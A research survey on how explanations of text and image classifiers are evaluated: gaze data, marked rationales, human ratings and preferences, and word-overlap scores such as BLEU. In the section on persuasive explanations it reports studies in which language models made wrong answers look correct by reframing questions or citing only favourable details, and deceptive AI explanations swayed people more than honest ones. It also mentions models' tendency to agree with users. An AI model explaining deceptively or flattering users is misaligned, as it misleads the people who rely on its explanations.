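A reader's eyes jump from place to place and stay fairly still for about 200 to 250 milliseconds at each stop, according to *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention* (2016). Each stop is called a fixation. An eye tracker records where each fixation lands and how long it lasts, and software assigns it to a word. The most common measure is total reading time, which adds up all the fixations on a word, including those from rereading. To turn this into a weight, researchers divide it by the time spent on the whole text:

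weight of a word = reading time on the word / reading time on all the words

Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, give the weights for one sentence from a film review, combined over several readers:

| Measure | The | film | often | achieves | a | mesmerizing | poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation only | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
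| Total reading time | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rereading time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Researchers often compare these weights with a model's word scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the words in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. They can compare the weights with a marked rationale using ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked word has more weight than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random weights score 0.5 on average.

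Suppose a person marks "mesmerizing poetry" as evidence that the review is positive. Pairing each of the two marked words with each of the five unmarked words gives ten pairs. By total reading time, the marked word has more weight in eight pairs, equal weight in one and less in one ("poetry" against "achieves"), so ROC-AUC is 0.85. With first fixation as the measure, ROC-AUC is 1. The score therefore depends on which eye-tracking measure researchers choose, as well as on where people looked.

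Readers also skip words. De Langis and Kang (2022) point out in *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* that people take in about 21 characters around the point they are looking at, so they can read many short words without fixating on them. A skipped word gets no weight, even if it is a "not" that reverses the meaning of the sentence. De Langis and Kang join each stop word to the nearest content word and give the group one score. This avoids empty scores, but a group's score can't show which word in it mattered.

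### Reading times and model scores

How well attention weights match human gaze depends on which weights researchers use. *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021) cites work in which weights from a model's last layer matched reading times better than word frequency did, and other work that found no meaningful correlation. In *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, Morger, Brandl and colleagues found strong correlations in German, Dutch, English and Russian for gradient-based scores, first-layer attention and attention flow. Attention flow treats attention weights as the widths of pipes connecting successive layers, and calculates how much could flow from each word through all the layers.

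*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compares several models with ZuCo, a set of recordings from 12 native English speakers. For part of ZuCo, the participants read 48 Wikipedia sentences both normally and while looking for a particular relation, such as the one between a person and an employer. The table shows rank correlations with human reading times on those sentences.

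| Source of the word scores | Normal reading | Looking for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| BERT trained on the relation task, attention flow | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| How rare each word is in British English | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| BERT, average last-layer attention | 0.12 | 0.12 |

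The E-Z Reader is a psychological model that predicts how long people look at each word in ordinary reading. RoBERTa and T5 are language models from the same period as BERT. BERT's attention appears almost unrelated to gaze when researchers use its last-layer weights, but closely matches gaze when they use attention flow.

The other rows make the close match less impressive. Word frequencies alone did better than two of the three language models. Training BERT on the relation task didn't bring it closer to the people doing that task, and all the attention-flow scores matched normal reading better than reading for the task. On the film-review sentences, attention flow correlated only weakly with reading times within a single word class (0.16 each for nouns and verbs). Much of the overall correlation may come from the difference between content words and short function words such as "the",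 which any reader or model could pick up without knowing the task.

Models that perform better don't necessarily match human gaze better. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) recorded the eye movements of 23 people reading 32 film plots of 200 to 250 words. They compared models only with the sessions in which people could see the plot, the question and five possible answers. They chose 16 plots on which most of their older networks had answered correctly and 16 on which most had failed, and used about five readers for each plot.

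They then measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between human and model weights, which is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and grows as they differ. Among the older networks (LSTMs and CNNs), those whose attention was closer to human gaze also answered more questions correctly. This didn't hold for XLNet, a newer model. It answered the most questions correctly, but its attention was significantly further from human gaze than the LSTMs' attention.

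Zhao and colleagues used a simpler measure, the overlap between the four words with the most attention and the four with the most reading time. A small sentiment classifier shared about half of these words with ZuCo's readers, and about 40% with seven people who had labelled 392 other sentences. In a 20-word sentence, four words picked at random would match 20% on average, so the overlap is probably not due to chance. Their correlations are harder to interpret because they averaged the absolute values, which gives even random weights a score of about 0.2 instead of 0.

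### Length, frequency and effort

People spend longer on long words and rare words, whatever they are reading for. In the sentence about "mesmerizing poetry", the rank correlation between total reading time and word length is 0.98, so an explanation that ranked the words by length would agree almost perfectly with the readers. "Mesmerizing" is both the longest word and the clearest sign of a positive review, so we can't tell from this sentence which property held people's attention.

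The same problem affects whole datasets. On ZuCo's film-review sentences, Brandl and colleagues found that word rarity and the E-Z Reader model matched human reading times better than attention flow from any of their language models. A random baseline is therefore too easy to beat when comparing explanations with gaze. An explanation should at least match gaze better than word length and frequency do before anyone treats the match as a sign of plausibility.

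Reading time also reflects effort. Sood and colleagues cite a classic model of reading in which people slow down for uncommon words, to connect important clauses, and to draw inferences at the ends of sentences. In their own recordings, people spent little time on pronouns, which they seemed to resolve easily. But a pronoun can be essential to an answer, for example when it is the only word that identifies who committed a crime. A person marking evidence might include that pronoun, but it would get little weight in a reference based on gaze.

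Brandl and colleagues tested how useful the words people read longest were for each task. They gave a BERT classifier the words of a sentence in order of human reading time, from longest to shortest, and tracked the probability of the correct label. On film reviews, the human order worked no better than the order from the E-Z Reader model, which doesn't depend on the task. On the relation task, the human order worked better than E-Z Reader's, and only the orders from two small networks trained for that task beat it.

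ZuCo's film-review readers may not have expected questions about sentiment, and so had little reason to look for evidence of it. Brandl and colleagues treat this part of the data as task-specific reading, but according to Zhao and colleagues, people read the sentences normally and had to rate the film for only 47 of the 400.

### How the task changes where people look

For the 48 sentences that people read in both ways, the rank correlation between the two sets of reading times was 0.72. The words were the same, so differences in length and frequency can't explain why the correlation was below 1. The difference in task could explain it, although noise in the recordings might too. Reading times from a general reading dataset may therefore be a poor reference for a classifier with a specific task.

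Another difficulty is that when people do the same task as the classifier, their gaze doesn't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. Someone deciding whether a message is polite will also look at the rude words, because they count against "polite". A marked rationale for "polite" would leave those words out.

De Langis and Kang avoided asking people to classify texts, both for this reason and to keep the reading fairly natural. They told 20 readers what style to expect in each block of short texts, such as polite tweets, but included a few texts in a different style. Other people read these texts expecting that style. Each word's score is the difference between the two groups' reading times for it.

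This cleverly deals with length and frequency, which are the same for both groups and so should mostly cancel out. But the score now depends on surprise. A reader who expects a rude tweet and finds a polite one may pause at the first polite word and read the rest quickly, even if later words are equally good evidence.

### Eye tracking on images

For images, each weight applies to a region instead of a word. Researchers place a small blur around each fixation and sum the blurs into a heat map, which they can compare with a model's attention or attribution map. Most of this work uses visual question answering, in which people and models answer questions about pictures.

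Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected the first human maps for this task by giving crowd workers blurred pictures and having them use a mouse to sharpen the parts that helped answer the question. These maps differed considerably from models' attention. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention in Reasoning*, object that such maps may not show where people look when they answer a question. That objection matters for studying human vision, but for judging explanations, a deliberate choice of what to sharpen may be an advantage, since it is closer to marking evidence than an eye movement is.

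Chen and colleagues recorded the eye movements of twenty people, who wore a headset with a built-in eye tracker, read a question, looked at the picture for three seconds and then answered. The main set has 1,422 questions about 987 pictures. Heat maps from half of the viewers predicted where the other half looked with an AUC of 0.895 (chance is 0.5), so people were highly consistent in where they looked.

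Some of that consistency comes from the picture rather than the question. When people answered different questions about the same picture, the rank correlation between their heat maps was still 0.71. For individual seconds of viewing, the correlation fell from 0.68 in the first to 0.44 in the third, as people moved from getting an overview to looking for the answer. A map that combines all three seconds therefore includes many early fixations that have little to do with the question, so using only the later fixations might give a better reference.

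The dataset also has boxes around the objects that each question depends on, which play much the same role as a marked rationale. Chen and colleagues scored each heat map by its average value inside the relevant box, in standard deviations above the average for the whole picture. These are the scores for the step in which people or models identify a property of an object, such as its colour:

| Heat map | Score inside the relevant box |
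|---|---|
| People who answered correctly | 4.17 |
| People who answered incorrectly | 2.03 |
| Model attention over detected objects | 3.24 |
| Model attention over a plain grid | 0.73 |

People who answered correctly looked much more at the relevant objects than people who answered incorrectly, who often looked at something eye-catching but irrelevant. In one example, the question involves a girl in jeans, and the distraction is a skirt. About 22% of answers were wrong, so a heat map that includes every viewer gives some weight to the places that misled people. Researchers can leave out viewers who answered incorrectly only if they recorded each person's answer along with their gaze.

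The eye movements of viewers who answered correctly are also hard to match for a model that attends to a plain grid. Its low score means it spread its attention almost as if the relevant object weren't there. The task is easier for the model that uses detected objects, because another system has already divided the picture into things worth attending to.

In *HumanVQA*, a more recent comparison, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used webcams to record the gaze of 20 people who saw the question either before or after the picture. They made attribution maps for four models by hiding random parts of each picture, much as LIME removes random words from a text. Two of the models process the picture separately from the question, and two process them together.

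Gaze was more concentrated when people knew the question in advance, and so were the maps of the two models that process the question and picture together. But Kang and colleagues compared only how spread out the maps were, and two maps can be equally concentrated on opposite corners of a picture. The pattern was also less clear across eleven models. Two versions of Qwen2.5 had the most concentrated maps, but the other nine models showed no clear order by type. Kang and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and it doesn't show that any model used the regions people looked at.

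Some researchers use gaze to train models instead of judging them. Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, penalised a model when its attention differed from the gaze of people wearing cameras. Its descriptions of what the wearer was doing improved by about 7%, and its predictions of what the wearer would do next by up to 11%. People tend to look at objects before they use them, so gaze is especially informative for this task. The gains show that gaze contains information that can improve a model's answers, but not that gaze is a good standard for judging its explanations.

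### Agreement between gaze and marked rationales

De Langis and Kang chose texts in which other people had already marked the words that conveyed the style. The words readers dwelt on partly overlapped with the marked words and with the words that models scored highly, but readers also dwelt on parts of the text that neither the annotators nor the models had picked out.

Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of gaze as a replacement for rationales in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*. Eye tracking in a laboratory costs at least as much as collecting rationales, so they used ordinary webcams. The readers, 126 in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German, saw a question and then read a paragraph to find the answer. The reference rationale was the answer itself, which crowd workers had marked in the paragraph. It averaged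 only two or three words.

Average reading times recovered the marked answers not much better than chance, with a mean ROC-AUC of about 0.6 in English and Spanish and 0.7 in German. Some of the apparent errors are reasonable, because a reader has to look at other words to find the answer and check it. The German answers were the shortest and the webcams tracked gaze most accurately for German, which may explain the higher score better than the language does.

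Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes a model's output score backwards through its layers to the input words, recovered the answers with scores from 0.67 to 0.96. The comparison favours LRP a little, because Brandl and colleagues left out texts that the model had answered badly. Still, many of the explanations agreed with the marked answers better than human gaze did. Because the gaze data differ from the marked answers, no explanation could get a perfect score against both.

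Part of the gap is measurement error. When ten people used the same laptop under the same lighting, the software's tracking accuracy ranged from 11% to 70%, averaging 20% for people with glasses and 54% for people without. On a small set of texts, the median ROC-AUC rose to between 0.77 and 0.81 for 19 unpaid volunteers, who had better tracking than the original English readers.

Some differences between gaze and marked rationales would remain even with better cameras. In the English data, answers were harder to recover from gaze the later they came in the paragraph, whereas a marked rationale would be the same wherever the answer came. Brandl and colleagues suggest that people stop reading once they find the answer. If it is in the first sentence, most other words get little or no reading time and the answer stands out, but if it is in the last, people have already read everything else.

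Gaze and rationales may not need to agree on every word if both lead researchers to choose the same explanation method. Brandl and colleagues ranked five methods for four models in three languages, once by agreement with the marked answers and once by agreement with gaze. The two rankings were significantly correlated for 9 of the 12 model-language pairs, with values from 0.52 to 0.97.

The lower end of that range allows important differences between the rankings. With five methods, a rank correlation of 0.5 can mean that the best and third-best methods swap places, as do the bottom two. A researcher would then choose a different method depending on the reference.

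The disagreements also follow a pattern. First-layer attention tended to rank higher against gaze than against marked answers, which fits the strong correlations that earlier work found between early-layer attention and reading times. The gradient-based methods generally did better against marked answers. Webcam gaze could be a reasonable substitute for rationales that can't be collected when comparing, say, two gradient methods. It is riskier for comparing attention with gradients, because gaze seems to be biased towards attention.

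## What do direct ratings and preferences measure?

With overlap scores and gaze data, researchers compare an explanation with something people did before they saw it. Researchers can also show people the explanation and ask what they think of it. Their answers are closer to measuring plausibility in the sense of how convincing an explanation is, and no reference rationale is needed. However, the answers depend on the exact question and on what people already believe.

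### Ratings, choices and rankings

In a rating study, a person sees a text, the model's label and the highlighted words, then rates how well the highlights support the label, often from 1 to 5. Researchers average the ratings over people and texts. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of attribution methods, states the premise behind such studies, that people more readily accept a method whose explanations match their own knowledge and experience.

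Raters without the relevant knowledge may prefer a worse explanation, such as a heat map that highlights features all dogs share instead of those that identify the breed.

People also use rating scales differently. Suppose Ann gives explanation A a 4 and explanation B a 5, while Ben gives them a 2 and a 3. Both prefer B by one point. But if Ann rates only A and Ben rates only B, A scores higher than B, 4 to 3.

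Asking people to choose between two explanations of the same output avoids this problem. But the choice doesn't show how good either explanation is, so people can prefer one explanation even when both are bad.

When there are more than two explanations, people can rank them from best to worst. A ranking of four contains six pairwise choices. Picking only the best one is quicker. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2026), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used this method to choose a language model for a larger experiment. Four annotators chose among arguments that four models had written about a set of 40 answers to everyday questions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, got the most votes, although the annotators found the choice hard because the arguments were so similar.

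### Turning choices into a score

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) tested whether training on human rationales makes a classifier's explanations more convincing. They trained two versions of a small neural network on the 1,800 film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated. Both give each sentence a weight before choosing a label. One learned its weights from the human rationales, and the other learned attention weights from the labels alone.

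Crowd workers saw two copies of a review, each with three sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label. They could also answer "equal". Strout and colleagues used the 166 test reviews that both versions had labelled correctly, and at least two workers had to agree on each result. In a second comparison, the attention version competed against three random sentences. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of reviews:

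| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Equal | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale-trained against attention | 72 | 34 | 60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Attention against random | 95 | 26 | 45 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

A win rate describes only one pair of methods. The Bradley-Terry model combines many pairs by giving each method i a strength s, with

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

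A program chooses the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Only their ratios matter, so we can set the strength of random sentences to 1. Excluding ties, the attention version beat random sentences 95 to 26, so its strength is 95/26 = 3.65. The rationale-trained version beat attention 72 to 34, so its strength is 3.65 × 72/34 = 7.74. The model predicts that the rationale-trained version would beat random sentences 7.74/(7.74 + 1) = 89% of the time.

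Strout and colleagues did not run that comparison, and the prediction falls to 79% if each tie counts as half a win. The prediction also assumes that each method's strength is a single number that stays the same in every comparison. This would be wrong if people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Two comparisons can't test the assumption, because some set of strengths will always fit them exactly.

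The preference makes sense. In one positive review, the rationale-trained version's top sentence called the performances "absolutely breathtaking", while the attention version's described the plot. But workers saw only correctly labelled reviews. Among reviews that both versions got wrong, Strout and colleagues noticed that the rationale-trained version tended to highlight support for the wrong label, while the attention version more often highlighted support for the right one. There were too few of these reviews to draw a firm conclusion, but training on human rationales may also make a model's mistakes more convincing.

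### Guessing the model's output

People can find an explanation convincing without understanding the model. Forward simulation tests their understanding instead, by asking them to guess the model's output from the text and the explanation. The score is the share of correct guesses.

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) reports such a test with a small neural network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist. Crowd workers saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and knew that the model could be wrong. They rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. Five workers judged each explanation, for a total of 15,300 guesses.

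| Source of highlights | Reviews, correct guesses | Reviews, confidence | Posts, correct guesses | Posts, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 52% | 3.40 | 62% | 3.52 |
| LIME, 500 altered copies | 80% | 3.56 | 74% | 3.64 |
| LIME, 5,000 altered copies | 85% | 3.67 | 76% | 3.67 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 87% | 3.69 | 74% | 3.62 |
| Gradients | 85% | 3.70 | 79% | 3.69 |

On film reviews, good highlights raised the share of correct guesses by about 35 percentage points but confidence by only 0.3 points. People's sense of how well they understand a model is therefore a poor substitute for checking their guesses.

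The model's mistakes are the hardest test, because people can't guess these outputs by labelling the text themselves. When the model had classified a positive review as negative, workers guessed its output 36% of the time from ten random words and 78% of the time from ten words chosen by deletion.

Even accurate highlights can mislead people who don't associate the highlighted words with the same label as the model does. One model had learned to associate the names "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews, which contributed to its mislabeling a negative review. Most workers who saw those names highlighted guessed wrong.

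Nguyen also compared workers' guesses with an automatic score, the average fall in the model's confidence as a program deletes the top words. For film reviews, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on the label and whether the model was right. For one group of newsgroup posts, the correlation was −0.16. This score resembles comprehensiveness, a test of faithfulness, so the correlations don't show whether human judgements agree with overlap scores.

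### Three tasks with different winners

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) compares nine methods, including two that choose text at random, on three tasks given to people. In the study, 367 crowd workers judged product reviews, and 121 people with university training judged scientific abstracts. The model had mislabelled half the texts in each task.

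In the model-choice task, people saw the highlights from a good classifier and a worse one that had given the same label, and chose the more reasonable classifier. In the evidence-only task, they saw three highlighted pieces without the rest of the text and guessed its class. In the uncertain-case task, they saw the model's label, its probability, and evidence for and against the label, then guessed the true class. A confident correct answer scored 1 and an unsure one 0.5, with the same amounts subtracted for wrong answers. These are the average scores for some of the methods on the abstracts:

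| Method | Model choice | Evidence only | Uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, phrases | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

LIME scored by far the highest in the evidence-only task but close to zero in the others. It finds words that clearly suggest the model's label, even when that label is wrong. In the evidence-only task, a person scores for guessing the same class as the model, so LIME still scored 0.64 on mislabelled abstracts. In the uncertain-case task, people had to find the true class, so good evidence for a wrong label could mislead them.

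The model's label also influenced people, who mostly went along with it even when the highlights were meaningless. On mislabelled product reviews, the average score in the uncertain-case task was −0.55 with random phrases and no better than −0.40 with any method.

Preferences between models were close to noise on the product reviews. The highest score in the model-choice task was 0.07, not significantly better than random highlights, and agreement among workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.05. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that when two explanations were about equally good, people tended to prefer the one with more highlighted pieces. This may have put a method based on decision trees at a disadvantage, because it usually highlighted only a few.

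People also penalised highlights that started or stopped in odd places, such as one that ran from "algorithm" at the end of one sentence into "In this paper, we". A method can therefore lose a comparison because of how it splits the text, even if it finds the right evidence. Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, studied related biases in how people read heat maps, including the effect of neighbouring words on how important a word seems.

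### Prior belief

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's beliefs instead of by its logic. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. The same argument about cats is equally valid, but people reject the bird version more often because its conclusion is less believable. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) uses this example to introduce a problem with simulation tests. If a model is usually right, people can guess its output by doing the task themselves and ignoring the explanation.

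González and colleagues suspect that Nguyen's workers did this. But in some cases highlights more than doubled the share of correct guesses about the model's mistakes, which suggests otherwise. Prior belief could still change which method performs best.

To test this, González and colleagues used models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage. Participants saw a question and a passage with the ten highest-scoring tokens highlighted, then selected the words they thought the model would choose. After each guess, they saw the real output. One model was good at the task. The researchers trained another to follow an odd rule, which was to find the last word of the question and select the first place it appeared in the passage. The table shows the share of correct guesses:

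| Highlights | Good model | Odd-rule model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Plain gradients | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients did better than plain gradients when people could rely on their own answers, but worse when they couldn't. Chiang and Lee had found that changing the instructions for marking rationales also reversed the ranking of these two methods.

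In a second experiment, people used the models' highlights to choose the better of two models. When one model was good and the other followed the odd rule, people chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients. When the weaker model was mediocre instead, they chose correctly 52% of the time with integrated gradients, barely better than chance, and 85% with plain gradients. About half of the comments from people using integrated gradients were complaints about irrelevant words.

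The second experiment split only 48 people across four conditions, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. González and colleagues also point out that integrated gradients might be more faithful and that an expert might make better use of them. They recommend testing explanations of both good and bad models, removing ambiguous questions, and rewarding accuracy so that workers don't rush. Another option is to invent a setting in which people have no prior beliefs to rely on, such as prescribing medicine to aliens.

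### Explanations that persuade

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. Herman warns that human evaluation can reward an explanation for matching a user's mistaken beliefs. Researchers then copy the methods that scored well, so the bias grows.

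Herman proposes building explanations in two steps. Researchers first make the most faithful version and test it without human judges. They then adapt it for users, for example by cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10, and can measure how much less faithful this makes it.

Herman offered an argument but no experiment. Later studies show how easily a written argument can change people's judgements. Palta and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions about social situations and general common sense. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against the correct answer, and did the same for one wrong answer. People then rated how likely the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Palta and colleagues call this rating "plausibility", but it is a rating of the answer. The change in the rating indicates how convincing the argument was.

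| Answers | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by almost half a point, and arguments against correct answers lowered theirs by more than a point. Arguments for correct answers also lowered the answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that if someone bothers to argue that an obvious answer is plausible, people may infer that it is no more than plausible. The length of the argument made almost no difference.

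The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of these changes may reflect differences between the two groups of raters. Comparing ratings made with arguments for an answer to ratings made with arguments against it avoids this problem, because Palta and colleagues collected both sets. The two sets still differ by 0.6 to 1.1 points, on questions that people can answer from everyday experience.

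Explanations can also make a model's mistakes look right. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), language models asked to explain wrong answers often reframed the question or mentioned only favourable details, which made the answers look correct to people and other models. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,199 people in which deceptive explanations changed belief in news headlines more than honest ones did. The researchers had not preregistered that comparison.

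Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who couldn't easily check the answers. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw different material with the answers. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

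| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full text of the model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Explanation arguing for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues found that one-sided explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5. With fewer than 100 judgements per figure, the smaller rise could easily be chance. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call "false trust", was highest when people saw no explanation. These results only partly support their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct.

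The explanations with arguments on both sides look more useful, since people who saw them accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. But if people had rated only how convincing each explanation was, they might have ranked the one-sided version higher. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that language models tend to agree with their users, which may make the models' explanations fit what people already believe.

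### Agreement between human judgements and overlap scores

Few studies collect both human judgements and overlap scores for the same explanations. Strout and colleagues had no human rationales for their test reviews, so they couldn't compare workers' preferences with overlap scores.

Schuff made the comparison on HotpotQA, a dataset in which a model answers a question and selects sentences as its explanation. In one example, the model gives the correct area of the Kalahari desert. Its explanation matches some of the human-marked sentences but includes an irrelevant fact about the size of another place and leaves out the sentence that contains the answer. F1 gives partial credit for the matching sentences, even though a reader couldn't use the explanation to check the answer.

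Schuff found that, across models, F1 poorly predicted how well people avoided accepting wrong answers. Automatic scores in general correlated only weakly with users' quality ratings.

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, found a similar gap for free-text explanations. How closely a model's explanation resembled a human-written one was a poor indicator of whether it helped people answer the question.

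These results are a good reason not to use an overlap score as a substitute for human judgement, but they come from selected sentences and free text. Overlap scores and human judgements could agree more closely for highlighted words, where missing evidence is often easy to see. Testing this would require ratings and token F1 for the same highlights, on texts the model labelled correctly and texts it labelled incorrectly.

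## How are explanations written in plain language scored?

Two good free-text explanations of the same label may share no words. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, give an example from e-SNLI. In the premise, a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by. In the hypothesis, he performs a mime act while angry people glare at him. One system generated the explanation that he "cannot be playing the accordion and performing a mime act at the same time". Another generated "Happy people are not angry people." Each identifies a real conflict between the sentences, so either is an acceptable reason for the label.

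A third system generated "people can not be playing and angry at the same time". This is false, but it shares seven words with the explanation about the accordion, while the correct sentence about happy people shares none.

### Criteria for human judges

*Rubrik's Cube* (2025) lists more than two dozen qualities that researchers have looked for in explanations and arguments, including clarity, completeness, factuality, plausibility and persuasiveness, many of which overlap. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats utility as a third broad quality alongside plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation has utility if it helps someone reach a goal.

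An explanation can score high on one criterion and low on another. In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021), people rated descriptions of a diagram in which cloudy weather affects both rain and a sprinkler, and either one makes the grass wet. "The grass is getting wet" had a median rating of 7 out of 7 for clarity, but only 1.5 for informativeness.

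The first studies scored explanations mainly on correctness. For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues checked by hand whether generated explanations were correct. In the human evaluation for e-ViL, a 2021 benchmark of explanations for tasks that combine images and text, people rate only the explanations of correct predictions. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, warn that leaving out the explanations of wrong predictions may make a system's explanations look better than they are.

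In pilot studies, raters found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the label. The model therefore received the correct label for every text and had to explain that label. This keeps the hard texts in the sample, but the model is then justifying an answer that somebody else chose.

### GPT-3 and crowd workers

Wiegreffe and colleagues used this method to compare crowd workers' explanations with those of GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI. They took 250 items from each of three datasets, CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI. The first two contain explanations for the same set of common-sense questions. Three people compared each pair of explanations and could call it a tie.

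GPT-3's prompts included 8 to 24 worked examples before each item. Crowd workers wrote the example explanations in one version, and the researchers wrote them more carefully in the other.

| Dataset | Crowd examples: prefer GPT-3 | Crowd examples: prefer crowd | Researchers' examples: prefer GPT-3 | Researchers' examples: prefer crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% | 20.3% | 78.9% | 7.2% |
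| ECQA | 34.4% | 52.7% | 45.7% | 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% | 63.6% | 40.7% | 49.6% |

GPT-3 is long out of date, so these results are now most useful as evidence about the crowd-written explanations, which many automatic scores use as the reference. People preferred GPT-3's explanation to the CoS-E reference about eleven times as often as the reverse. Some CoS-E references make no sense. For example, *WT5?!* (2020) quotes a question about what you fill with ink to print, where the answer is "printer" and the explanation is "health complications".

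To find out the reasons for the preferences, Wiegreffe and colleagues had people rate each explanation on seven criteria: whether it was general, grammatical, factual and acceptable overall, and whether it added new information, supported the label and gave the right amount of information. GPT-3's explanations scored close to the maximum for generality, grammar and factuality, but they added little new information, with a mean of about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.6 for ECQA's explanations and 0.2 for e-SNLI's.

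The overall rating barely reflected this weakness. These are the rank correlations between each criterion and acceptability:

| Criterion | Correlation with acceptability |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.31 |
| Generality | 0.25 |
| Supports the label | 0.22 |
| Factuality | 0.17 |
| Amount of information | 0.16 |
| New information | 0.05 |

If raters judge only whether explanations are acceptable, a system that writes clean, true sentences but explains very little could therefore score highly. Raters also disagreed about what was acceptable. The three raters unanimously accepted only 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for the common-sense questions and 31.5% of those for e-SNLI.

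### BLEU and other word-overlap scores

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most papers also report automatic scores. The most common is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and which Camburu and colleagues adopted for e-SNLI. It measures how many of an explanation's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in a reference explanation:

BLEU-N = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

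Here p₁ is the share of the explanation's single words that occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word runs, and so on. A word counts as matched at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The brevity penalty is 1 unless the explanation is shorter than the reference, in which case it is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the explanation and r is the number in the reference.

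In one e-SNLI pair, a white dog runs on a race track in one sentence and around his yard in the other. The human explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." One system could leave out "not" and write "A race track is usually in someone's yard", while another could write "Few people have a racing circuit at home". Each has eight words and the human reference has nine, so both get a brevity penalty of e^(−1/8), or 0.88.

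| | "A race track is usually in someone's yard" (wrong) | "Few people have a racing circuit at home" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Two-word runs matched | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Three-word runs matched | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Four-word runs matched | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
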